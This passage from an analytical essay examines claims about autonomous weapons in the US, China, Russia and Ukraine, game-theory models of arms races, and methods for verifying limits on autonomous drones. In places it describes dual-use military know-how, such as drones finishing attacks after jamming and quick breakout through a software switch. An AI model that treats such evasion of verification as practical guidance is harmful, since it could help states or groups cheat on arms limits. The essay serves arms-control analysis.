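In both cases the analysts began with what Soviet factories could produce if the leadership gave the order. They knew this was an upper limit, and the 1958 estimate uses the word "could". Politicians and newspapers then repeated the figure as what the Soviet Union would have. Work's rule of planning around what rivals can do, whatever they intend, can lead to the same mistake. The rule is sensible for a general deciding what to prepare for, but the resulting number does not predict what rivals will build.

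Khrushchev wanted the Americans to believe his boast that the Soviet Union was producing missiles like sausages. Weak states and ambitious companies gain from exaggerating their weapons, and a rival's defence ministry may gain from repeating the exaggeration. Claims about Kim Jong Un's AI drones and Kronshtadt's swarm deserve the same suspicion.

The comparison with Cold War fears of a Soviet lead is limited. The United States was then estimating numbers of weapons, and a wrong number is easier to correct than a wrong claim about software. The Soviet Union was also actually behind in long-range weapons, whereas China leads the world in making small drones.

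### When an early claim comes true

By about 1970 the Soviet Union did have more intercontinental missiles than the United States, but the missile gap warnings of 1960 were about the early 1960s, and officials used them to justify spending in those years. The Soviet Union also built many of its missiles after the United States had decided on a force of about 1,000, and after Khrushchev had to back down over Cuba in 1962. American fears may therefore have helped create the later gap, though it is hard to establish how much, since Moscow had other reasons to want more missiles.

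A reader who believed in 2021 that the Kargu-2 had hunted people by itself could point to the V2U four years later and say that the fear was justified. It was justified as a fear about where the technology was going. But a government that changed its rules in 2021 because it thought weapons were already hunting people by themselves would have acted on a mistake, and would have lost four years in which it could have negotiated or tested its own weapons.

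Esper said in 2019 that he expected Russia to keep deploying "increasingly high tech AI capabilities" in combat. Russia's V2U and Molniya drones fit this forecast, but he named no weapon or date, so it was almost certain to come true while Russia was at war. It deserves some credit, but less than a precise forecast would.

Underestimating a rival is just as possible as exaggerating the threat. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who had told reporters in 1961 that there was no missile gap, said in 1965 that the Soviet Union had given up trying to match American numbers. The Soviet Union overtook the United States within about five years. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974 that many American forecasts of Soviet missiles during the 1960s had been too low. Analysts embarrassed by one exaggeration may underestimate the next threat.

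The Uran-9, a Russian ground combat robot, was a poor guide to Russian autonomy as a whole. Overt Defense's *Russia's Killer UGV "Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks"* (2019) attributes to an unnamed BAE analyst the estimate that ground robots would need another 10 to 15 years to handle such complex tasks. Ukrainska Pravda attributes the same figure to the Russians. The estimate still looks reasonable for vehicles that fight like a small tank. Autonomy in flying drones advanced much faster, because the sky has fewer obstacles than a street and a drone that costs a few thousand dollars can fail often and still be worth launching.

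### What secrecy hides

U-2 photographs of airfields settled the Cold War dispute over bombers, and satellite photographs of missile sites, taken from August 1960, settled the one over missiles. Satellites cannot photograph the software that decides whether a drone waits for an operator. The Ukrainians learned how the V2U works because it fell on their territory, and they learned more when its makers removed the modem. Nobody has such wreckage from a Chinese swarm, so the public evidence about China consists of parades, articles, advertisements and tenders.

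These sources leave out secret weapons, which matter most. A ministry doesn't publish requests for proposals for a secret programme, so Probasco and colleagues could have read every public tender and still missed an autonomous weapon. Bresnick thinks the PLA keeps its definition of intelligentised warfare vague on purpose. Public evidence cannot refute an American official's claim that China already has weapons that choose their own targets, but it gives no good reason to believe the claim either.

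The intelligence that Work mentioned in 2015 may have been much better than the old article he quoted, but only officials who had seen it could judge. Even for the V2U, outsiders don't know how many Russia has launched, how often its software picks the wrong target, or whether the crews that launch it know what it will attack.

A Chinese analyst trying to check the accuracy of claims about American autonomous weapons would face the same difficulty from the start, because American officials will not say whether such weapons exist.

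## Whether the reasoning is the same on every side

Chinese specialists write about American military AI despite American officials' silence. Most of the specialists whom Western researchers have studied think the United States is ahead and China must hurry, while some Americans think China is ahead and their own country must hurry. But two governments can make the same argument in very different circumstances, and they may misjudge each other in different ways.

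### The argument in Chinese

Chinese officers and engineers come closer to the American argument than China's official papers do. *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (Dahm 2020), by a retired US Navy intelligence officer, draws on articles in official PLA media, mostly published after the 2019 white paper. PLA writers cited the findings of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the Pentagon's AI strategy and its new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center as evidence that the United States meant to dominate the field. They also cited American calls for an alliance against Chinese AI, and Putin's remark about ruling the world. The military scholars Dahm quotes all thought that China was well behind the United States. They pointed to the Third Offset, and even to progress with unmanned systems in Russia, a friendly country, to show how far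 the PLA had to go.

If Nocetti is right that Putin was reacting to China's national AI plan, the PLA writers' own government prompted the remark they quoted as a warning.

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* covers 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022 with the words for "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. In one from 2017, Wang Li of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence company, wrote that the leading military powers had released the Third Offset strategy to "widen the gap with potential opponents". Wang added that "being backward means being under the control of others" and that China "urgently needs to catch up".

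Wang makes most of the adversary argument, giving a forecast about the rival, a disadvantage and the conclusion that China must act. Neither Wang nor the American officials who say they "may be compelled" argue that having the technology would remove the disadvantage, or that no agreement could limit both sides. The sentence about being backward also draws on Chinese memories of defeat by better-armed foreign powers in the nineteenth century, which have no close American equivalent.

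Chinese writers used this reasoning long before the Third Offset. In 1988 Qian Xiaojiang described rapid American progress in software for military decisions and urged China to "have some sense of urgency". Few articles followed until 2015. Interest then grew quickly, partly because of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat leading players of the board game Go in 2016. AlphaGo was a civilian project, but Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University drew a military lesson from it, writing that a country that fails to catch up in AI may never do so "because war may not give you time to catch up".

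Some of the similarity comes from copying. Puranen and Kukkola argue that the United States, China and Russia built their forces by watching one another, especially in smaller wars such as Kosovo in 1999 and Georgia in 2008. Dahm found that PLA writers borrowed the American "OODA loop", a model of combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Some analysts see close similarities between China's 2017 AI plan and two White House reports from 2016. So when American and Chinese officers agree that AI will decide the next war, their agreement is weaker evidence for that claim than two independent judgements would be.

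American and Chinese strategists do not agree on what to build. According to Dahm, the Americans mostly ask how AI can help destroy enemy forces, while the Chinese want to use it to paralyse the networks that connect those forces. A PLA officer who accepts that America is ahead might ask for software that finds the weak point in a command system, and have little interest in a drone that identifies vehicles.

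### Rivals citing each other in 2026

The PLA's reaction to the American plan for an "unmanned hellscape" in the Taiwan Strait shows that what Chinese officials say for effect differs from what Chinese specialists think. In *Crossing a Hellscape*, a note for the US Naval War College, Easton (2026) quotes a Chinese defence ministry spokesman who said that the plan's advocates "should prepare to burn in hell". The military's main news outlet called the United States a "paper tiger". But many Chinese military experts take the plan seriously and regard large numbers of cheap drones as one of the keys to future war.

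The Chinese experts mostly advise countering the drones. Easton lists their proposals, which include laser weapons for ships, better intelligence and electronic warfare, and attacks on American supply lines. The experts accept that the American drones are a threat but don't conclude that China must match them. The PLA is building swarms anyway. Some also think, correctly, that the Americans want to weaken China's determination to attack Taiwan, which is the aim of deterrence by denial.

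Arguments for cheap, mass-produced weapons now appear in both the United States and China. Hicks presented Replicator in 2023 as an answer to China's numbers. Lau, in *Is US replicating what China's been doing for a decade*, reported analysts' view that the Americans were doing what China had already been doing. In March 2026 *PLA Daily* published an article on how swarms can win by quantity. The U.S. Army War College's *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* warned that if the PLA moved towards cheap, mass-produced systems, its adversaries would have to spend more on cheap ways to stop them. Nothing shows that the Chinese author was answering Replicator, and an army may want cheap drones for its own reasons. But officials on both sides who want money for drones, or for defences against them, can now quote the other side.

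The two governments also accuse each other of having fewer limits. In early March 2026, a reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about talks between the Pentagon and AI companies on tools for probing Chinese power grids and other networks. A person familiar with the Pentagon's position had described this as a response to "what's coming out of China and the lack of guardrails". Mao replied that the United States was the leading source of instability in cyberspace (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026).

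Eight days after the ministry posted that reply, Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, criticised "the unrestricted application of AI by the military". Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that he was answering a question about the Pentagon's demand that American companies allow unrestricted military use of their AI. Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* carries a fuller text, in which Jiang warned that the world of the film *The Terminator* could come true. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had given China a strong example to use against the United States.

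### Exchanging the names

To test how much a claim depends on the particular rival, one can swap the countries' names and check whether the claim is still true.

| Claim | With the names exchanged | Is it still true? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, 2017: America is widening its lead, so China must catch up | China is widening its lead, so America must catch up | Not for AI in 2017, but it would fit the mass production of small drones today |
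| Hu, 2016: if China falls behind in AI, war may leave it no time to catch up | If America falls behind in AI, war may leave it no time to catch up | Yes |
| Hicks, 2023: cheap drones will help to overcome China's larger numbers | Cheap drones will help to overcome America's larger numbers | No, China has more ships and soldiers |
| A person familiar with the Pentagon's position, 2026: America is responding to China's lack of guardrails | China is responding to America's lack of guardrails | Jiang implied something close to it, and neither side has proved its version |

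Hu's claim doesn't depend on any fact about the United States, so planners in Moscow, Seoul or Washington could adopt it unchanged. Work's warnings about falling behind are close to it. An American who finds this reasoning convincing when Work offers it also has to find it convincing when Hu does, and so cannot treat the Chinese version as a sign of aggression.

Hicks's claim would not hold if the two countries swapped places. This counts in its favour, because the claim depends on a real difference between them that anyone can check by counting ships. A claim that would serve any country equally well is usually about rivalry in general and gives no information about the rival.

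Ukraine and Russia are a clearer case. Both armies can truthfully say that the enemy jams their drones, so the drones must be able to finish an attack alone, but only Ukraine can add that it needs them to drive out an invader. Russian officials tend to conflate the practical reason for a weapon with the justification for fighting with it.

### Leaders and followers

RAND (2026) reports that the PLA regards AI as central to its goal of matching or surpassing the American military by mid-century. A country trying to catch up would not want an agreement that froze the present gap. It would also welcome the changes in technology that Xi hopes will let China overtake the United States, while the country in the lead has more reason to fear such changes.

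*Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, a CSET study of 58 articles from 2016 to 2020, found that Chinese experts often used the gap with the United States to justify more research and investment. A smaller gap might therefore weaken their case, but the study describes it as unclear whether, or how far, China would hold back in response to US restraint.

A leader can also hold its rival back, which a follower usually can't. Lee observes in *Overtaking on the Curve* that fear of China's potential in defence AI was enough for the United States to restrict China's access to advanced chips in late 2022. China had no comparable control over American computing to use in response.

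Nuclear forces add another difference. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), nuclear states are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways if they are confident that they could retaliate after a first strike. If so, the states with the most to fear from a first strike will be in the greatest hurry to adopt AI, whatever their rivals say about drones. This fits the Russian worries that Zysk describes.

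### Attackers and defenders

Taiwan's case for drones differs from China's even if both buy the same model. *Embracing a Hellscape Strategy to Defend Taiwan* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that Taiwan itself combine uncrewed aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles with artillery, mines and mobile air defences. Most of these would threaten only a force that came to attack the island. A short-range explosive boat can sink a landing ship but cannot land soldiers in China or hold a Chinese port.

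Chinese drones of the same type could clear the way for an invasion. China could avoid Taiwan's boats by not sending a fleet, but Taiwan has no similar way to avoid a Chinese swarm, and this difference holds whoever owns the island. American long-range drones are harder to classify, because some could reach ports and airfields in mainland China.

### What each side can see

The United States publishes far more about its military AI than China does. Dahm notes that the Pentagon requested $841 million for direct spending on AI in fiscal year 2021, excluding AI within other weapons programmes. China publishes no comparable figure. The South China Morning Post reported a warning from CNAS that Chinese secrecy could one day lead to a "strategic surprise" for the United States. American officials have to guess at Chinese programmes they cannot see, and cautious officials will guess high.

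Rivals can misjudge even an open government's forces, because public plans often promise more than the government delivers. CSET found that Chinese experts sometimes relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American spending and forces. A Chinese officer who believed Replicator's target would have expected far more drones than American forces received.

Openness also gives a rival evidence of broken or missing limits. The world learned of the Pentagon's demand for fewer restrictions because an American company refused it and the dispute became public. Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world* reported the Chinese warning alongside the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. If a Chinese company refused a similar demand from the PLA, outsiders would probably never hear about it.

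It is hard to say whether the United States or China has fewer limits on autonomous weapons. They can both be right that the other has fewer only if they mean different kinds of limit. The United States requires a review that officials can waive, while China has stated a stricter principle but has no known rule that puts it into practice. Japan's ban on its own developers is firmer than either.

### Mistakes about the other side

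American and Chinese specialists have tended to overrate each other. CSET compared what 58 Chinese authors wrote about American military AI with public reporting and found that they usually overestimated how advanced it was. Its researchers likened this to American fears of a missile gap during the Cold War. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* describes Chinese writers who admired American AI and hoped to catch up, at a time when a popular view in Washington was that China had already won.

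Bresnick began his study of Chinese articles after repeatedly hearing in the United States that China was catching up or pulling ahead in military AI, and that it cared less about the risks. He told Lawfare that when he asked people in government and industry why they believed this, their answers never quite satisfied him.

However, Chinese authors mostly overrated what the United States already had, while Americans such as Chaillan overrated how quickly and certainly China would win. The Chinese exaggerations came from reading American publicity, and the American ones came from guessing at what China kept secret.

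Specialists on both sides may also share a mistake about the technology. According to an article from NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the US National Defense University, Work suggested in 2017 that AI might change the nature of war, much as PLA theorists do. The article also reports that some American experts think those theorists overestimate AI and overlook its weaknesses. Two armies that overestimate AI will each exaggerate the danger of lacking it, even if they judge each other's arsenals correctly.

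Some errors understate what a rival can do or allows itself to do. *A comparative analysis of the United States and China's experience*, an article in a Russian journal, states that American doctrine rules out fully autonomous weapons and always keeps a person "in the loop". This common misreading, which Horowitz describes, makes the United States look more restrained than its directive requires. PLA spokesmen who mock American drones also understate them in public, though Easton thinks the Chinese authorities find the ideas behind them disquieting and are probably not convinced that the United States has made them work. If so, their private view of Replicator is fairly accurate.

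The Chinese evidence is also getting old, since the articles in these three studies end in 2022, before Replicator and before Russia used the V2U. People who write about military AI tend to favour it. Li Hao and Du Yanbo, two of the few sceptics among the 140, warned that adopting AI hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the PLA.

### When both sides reason this way

Suppose two states each decide whether to arm with autonomous weapons or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. Each scores the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The tables show the scores for the state that is choosing. In the first table, both states most prefer that neither arms.

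| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 1 |
| Arm | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, or 1 + 3*p*. Arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is more than one half.

Suppose the true chance is 0.6. Holding back is worth 2.8 and arming 2.6, so the state should hold back. An official then makes a false threat claim that lowers the government's estimate to 0.4. Holding back now seems worth 2.2 and arming 2.4, so the state arms. The rival sees this and has a good reason to arm too, so the official's false claim has now come true.

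Swaine (2022), writing for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours American military restraint, describes a second way this can happen, arguing that exaggerated American claims undermine people in China who favour moderation. In terms of the table, the claims reduce the actual chance that China will hold back as well as the American estimate of it.

A claim can also change the decision without changing *p*. If officials exaggerate how badly a state without these weapons would do, the score for holding back alone might fall from 1 to 0. The state would then hold back only if the chance were above two thirds, so 0.6 would no longer be enough. An error in step 2 of the adversary argument can therefore distort the decision as much as an error in step 1.

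In the second table, each state would most like to be the only one that arms.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Arm | 4 | 2 |

Arming is now worth one point more than not arming, whatever the rival does. The state arms whether its estimate of the rival is right, too high or too low, so better intelligence would not change its decision. Both states end with 2 points when each could have had 3.

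The prisoner's dilemma is less hopeless if the states face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each holds back until the other arms, and then arms for good. A state that keeps holding back scores 3 every time, while one that breaks the arrangement scores 4 once and 2 from then on. Holding back is the better choice if each state gives the next round more than half the weight of the present one. The arrangement works only if each side can detect cheating. Accurate reports also matter again, because a false report of cheating would end the arrangement.

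The one-half threshold in the trust dilemma depends on the scores being evenly spaced. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use a much wider spread for a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. They think such a race could lead to war, AI that nobody controls, or the end of democracy in the winning country. Their printed table seems to list each pair of scores in reverse order, but their description implies 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. With those scores, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is more than one in nine, so a threat claim that lowered its estimate from 0.6 to 0.4 would not change its decision.

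Two states can also both be in a trust dilemma without knowing it. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) surveyed US senators and people standing in for Soviet political leaders, and examined both governments' declarations. The results suggested that each side most wanted both to disarm but believed that the other most wanted to arm alone. A government that believes this expects its rival to arm regardless, so it arms as well. The evidence is only suggestive, because politicians like to sound peaceful and the stand-ins may have misjudged Soviet leaders.

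### Taiwan, Ukraine and peacetime research

Taiwan's preferences probably fit neither table. Its case is an offset claim, so it might prefer both sides to have autonomous drones rather than neither. China may well prefer the opposite, since its ships would be safer if neither side had them. Misjudging China's drones would then affect Taiwan's decision far less than misjudging its landing ships.

China could show that it prefers joint restraint by offering to limit its own swarms in return for limits on American and Taiwanese drones. Its 2022 proposal does not include such an offer. Taiwan and the United States could show that their concern is China's fleet by offering to cut drone orders if China reduced the forces it would need for an invasion.

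The prisoner's dilemma better fits the front in Ukraine. An army whose drones can finish an attack despite jamming does better whether or not the enemy's drones can do the same. If Ukrainian intelligence had been wrong about the V2U, Ukraine would still have had the same reason to let its own drones finish attacks alone, though it might have prepared its defences differently. The reported strike near Bakhmut is consistent with this, because Ukrainian forces seem to have abandoned a restriction that their own leaders imposed. An army that stopped using such drones after the other side stopped would be evidence of a trust dilemma. A lasting ceasefire might make that more likely, because each side would have something to lose by starting again.

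Peacetime research is the area most likely to be a trust dilemma, so false claims can do the most harm there. If Work was right that no lead would last, a state gains little by arming alone. Katzke and Futerman reach their conclusion by assuming that states mainly want to survive. But Hegseth wants to extend an American lead, and China's State Council wanted a "first-mover advantage". Such governments may value a lead more than joint restraint, which would make their situation a prisoner's dilemma instead.

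A government's reaction to learning that its rival is weaker or more cautious than expected would help to show whether it is in a trust dilemma or would rather stay ahead. In a trust dilemma, such news should make it more willing to hold back. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, because it continued after the fear of a German bomb had passed. CSET's researchers found that Chinese experts thought their country was behind, and advised the United States to avoid an arms race but also to preserve its lead by restricting the PLA's access to chips, data and skilled people. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude from the second recommendation that Americans would rather stay ahead than have both sides stop. If a government slowed a weapons programme because its rival turned out to be behind, that would be strong evidence of a trust dilemma, but none seems to have done so with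 autonomous weapons.

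## Whether limits could be verified

A government that would rather see both sides hold back still takes a risk by doing so if it cannot find out whether its rival has. Verification means checking, by methods each party accepts, that the others are keeping an agreement. Step 4 of the adversary argument, that no reliable agreement could limit both sides, depends largely on whether limits on autonomous weapons could be verified. The American national commission that opposed a global ban in 2021 wrote that "arms control of AI-enabled weapon systems is currently technically unverifiable", though it also proposed looking for technical means to change that. The German physicist Altmann quotes and disputes the commission's sentence in *Verification Is Possible* (2024).

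### One drone, two kinds of software

The same drone can wait for its operator to pick a target or pick one itself, depending on its software, so an inspector could not tell from its exterior who picks the target. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wrote in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that changing from one mode to the other "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch".

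Altmann concludes that nobody can confirm in advance that an armed drone is unable to attack on its own. He expects armed forces to refuse to let inspectors read the software because it would be far too intrusive. Even if they agreed and the inspectors found no such capability, the owner could install a different version soon afterwards.

Breakout, a quick move from compliance to a useful banned capability, is unusually easy with autonomous weapons because it can take only a software update. A state could keep the permitted software on 10,000 drones and the banned version on a server, and switch in the time it takes to update the drones, whereas a state that broke a limit on battleships needed years to build one.

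Breakout is harder than this suggests because software that has never flown without an operator may attack the wrong vehicles, including friendly ones. Gubrud and Altmann expect that any militarily useful system would need extensive testing. Breakout can also be hard to hide, since a drone's hardware can show that it has no operator. When the Russian V2U lost its modem in late 2025, Ukrainian investigators could tell that nobody was steering it. The presence of a radio does not show that a person is in control, however, because a drone with one may still choose its own targets.

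Altmann would have preferred a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, because inspectors can see bomb bays, guns and the attachment points under a wing. He thinks it is too late for such a ban, because around 40 countries already have armed drones.

### Why states refuse inspectors

Even where inspection would work, states often refuse it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain this with a model of two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches it. For an agreement to be possible, the watching state must see enough that it would probably detect secret arming, but not so much that it would do better to use what it has learned to attack or to build up its own forces. If detection requires more access than this limit allows, the two states cannot make a deal.

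They also prove that if inspectors learned nothing except whether the state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The state could let in more inspectors until cheating was almost certain to fail. On this account, the main obstacle to an agreement is what else inspectors would see, rather than mistrust.

In the 1990s, the office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who could confirm that the programmes had ended would also have learned how to reach him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, but American officials took its obstruction of inspectors as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

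Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because spies could see such large ships under construction. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how little war material it had, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

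Coe and Vaynman chose their cases, so the cases cannot show how often this trade-off is decisive. But the arms races they cover account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

The trade-off between verification and security looks severe for autonomous weapons. To show that a drone swarm needs human operators, a state would have to let inspectors examine its software, control stations and probably its depots. The inspectors could learn what the cameras recognise, which radio frequencies to jam and where to aim missiles on the first day of a war. Taiwan could hardly give China that information about drones meant to stop an invasion.

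To find which technologies create this problem, *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 arms technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely each has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb. But the technology is confined to a few sites, so inspectors can visit without learning much about the rest of the army. Drones since 2006 are widespread, and their military and civilian uses are also hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and also include cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology in it. States have agreed on almost no limits on these technologies, and the main exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has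 no formal verification.

Only five technologies fall in the dead zone, so other explanations are possible, including that armies find drones and vehicles too useful to limit. Verifying limits on autonomy is also a narrower problem than the one Vaynman and Volpe studied. An inspector would have to tell apart two military drones, only one of which waits for an operator, and that is probably harder than telling an army drone from a farmer's.

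One proposal for AI is that states limit what others do with the technology instead of what they possess. An observer would then need to see only the effects, but a state could respond to a violation only after the harm was done.

### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a state gains 10 if it cheats and nobody notices, loses 5 if others find out, and gets 0 if it complies. Let *p* be the chance that others find out. Cheating is then worth 10(1 − *p*) − 5*p* on average, or 10 − 15*p*, so complying is better only if *p* is more than two thirds. In general, the chance of detection has to exceed the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

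| Gain if nobody notices | Cost if others find out | Detection must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 20 | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 4 | 5 | 44% |

A heavier penalty can make up for weak inspection, but only if the other states impose it. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), a think tank, argues that Washington tends to keep to an agreement long after opponents have stopped, to protect the negotiating process. The 1987 missile treaty partly fits this description. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but did not leave until 2019. If rivals expect such patience, the third row is closer to their real choice than the first.

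The last row shows the case where a state gains less by cheating. Aircraft shelters and interceptor drones would reduce the gain from a secret swarm, and a state can build them without anyone's agreement. Treaty terms also affect the gain. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden weapons change the balance less. By the same reasoning, a treaty that let states keep autonomous defences against missiles and drones would need less monitoring than one that banned those defences.

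In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann expect inspections, intelligence and records of attacks to deter cheating, because the risk of being caught would outweigh "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". This is harder to argue since the war in Ukraine, where armies now have good evidence that drones hit far more often when they can finish an attack without a radio link.

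Repeated inspections are more likely to find a violation. If each has a 20 per cent chance, four have a 59 per cent chance between them and five have 67 per cent, just over the threshold in the first row. But this works only if the cheating lasts through five inspections and others discover it before the cheater benefits. A state that installs the banned software on the first night of a war will have benefited by morning. Inspectors can do little about that, so deterrence would depend on how other states respond.

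The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which could end an agreement that everyone was keeping, and it relies on governments' guesses. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell a test from an earthquake, but no measurement could settle how many were enough. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses the episode to argue that "adequate" verification is a political judgement, and that opponents of a treaty can keep raising the standard. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspectors.

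### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could count weapons and record their types. Under the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, states exchanged photographs of their tanks and let others visit their bases, and Altmann proposes something similar for remotely operated weapons. This could work for jet drones like Russia's Okhotnik or for the large uncrewed submarines that China has paraded. It would miss most small drones, since an ordinary-looking warehouse can hold thousands. Inspectors also couldn't learn anything about the weapons' software from a correct count.

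States could use satellites to watch for tests, since a trial with a hundred drones is hard to hide. But an observer might not be able to tell whether people were steering the drones, and engineers can do much of the work in simulation. A state at war can also develop weapons without a test range, as Russia did when it changed the V2U drone between batches while using it in combat.

The most developed proposal is to check each attack afterwards. Gubrud and Altmann designed it to work without showing inspectors anything useful to an enemy:

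1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the order to attack, and who was operating and commanding. The weapon makes its own recording. The army keeps both.
2. A computer turns each recording into a short code called a hash. Changing a single bit of the recording would produce a different code, and nobody can work back from the code to the recording.
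3. Devices on the station and the weapon store the codes with the time. Their design is public, so Gubrud and Altmann call them "glass boxes". The station also sends its code to the weapon, as proof that the two were in contact.
4. An international organisation collects the codes during inspections.
5. Months later, it picks some attacks and asks for the recordings. If a recording still produces the same code, the army has not altered it since.

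This is a good answer to the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because the organisation sees a recording only after it is out of date. Altmann thinks the added burden would be small, since armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks.

The records would not cover any weapon without a glass box. They can show that an operator ordered the recorded attacks, but not that no other attacks took place. Altmann suggests looking for signs of unrecorded autonomy, such as reactions too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control.

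Jamming is a more serious problem because the scheme relies on a working link at the moment of attack. A drone that destroys itself would have to send its data back just before impact. Altmann acknowledges that the scheme needs further work for such weapons, which are used in much of the fighting in Ukraine. If the treaty counted marking a vehicle as the decision to attack, the records could still show that a pilot had done so before losing contact.

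A complete record can also hide a poor decision, because it will show human control even if the operator approves every target on the screen. On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, where Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) cites a Military Times investigation that identified the likely cause as an AI-driven targeting system with old data that still listed the site as a military compound. If so, the strike might have passed a test of whether a person gave the order, though the recordings would at least have preserved what that person was shown.

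Investigators could also examine particular incidents. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends following the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a state that suspects a violation request a surprise "challenge inspection". But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that nobody has ever carried one out. Wreckage is better evidence, but the side that collects it is usually the one making the accusation, and a drone that falls on its owner's territory or into the sea may leave nothing to examine. The UN panel on Libya had the authority to investigate but could not establish who chose the Kargu-2's targets.

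A treaty could instead ban a category whose effects are visible, such as autonomous weapons aimed at people. Gubrud and Altmann would allow machines to shoot down incoming missiles under supervision but never to attack a person on their own. Witnesses and video can show that drones targeted people, which makes a violation easier to suspect. Investigators would still have to show that no pilot was involved, because remotely piloted drones target people too. A wreck that had no radio but carried software trained to recognise people would be strong evidence. The ban would not cover attacks on vehicles with people inside, and an owner could change a weapon's target list as easily as any other part of its software.

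States might try to avoid having to inspect software by requiring every attack drone to carry a radio. Anyone who recovered a wreck could check for the radio, but a drone that chose its own targets after the enemy jammed its radio would still comply.

### Proposals designed for large AI models

Most of the technical proposals of 2025 and 2026 are about the training of advanced AI models, which is much easier to detect than a small drone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers how to locate the chips used for AI, check that nobody is using known chips for a large training run, and confirm that test results are genuine. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, with the power and cooling to run them. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be verifiable for similar reasons.

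Inspectors could visit every large data centre in Russia and learn nothing about the V2U, which needs only one small computer.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, come closest to a method for verifying limits on drones. They propose enclosing an AI chip in tamper-proof casing with a second processor, which could prove to outsiders how the chip had been used or block forbidden uses. A state could then prove that its drones required a person's approval. They call this "still quite speculative" and do not know how to stop an army from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war begins. They also say that a chip can hardly detect whether it is controlling a drone.

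Aarne and Petrie's proposal for checking manufacture shows how demanding the threshold is. If inspectors closely examined one device in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered devices. These inspections alone would not deter the cheat in the first row of the table, but they are meant as one of several layers.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with the missiles covered by the 1987 INF Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable test exists for AI, because researchers cannot yet interpret a neural network well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. Even if they could, the test would apply only to the software installed that day.

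The missile talks are somewhat encouraging. American negotiators first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The two sides agreed after the Americans proposed access to a single factory, with a sensor that identified banned missiles without revealing the details of others. The sealed records of attacks are meant to provide an equally narrow measurement for autonomy.

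Even narrow measurements can reveal more than their designers intend. Daley warns that a state has to consider what a rival might infer with future software from data collected now. Gubrud and Altmann describe their codes as gibberish to anyone who steals them, but each code has a timestamp and represents one attack. A full list would show when a unit was busy and when it stopped firing, perhaps for lack of drones. Collecting the codes only after a long delay would reduce the danger but also slow detection.

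### Limits that held with weak verification

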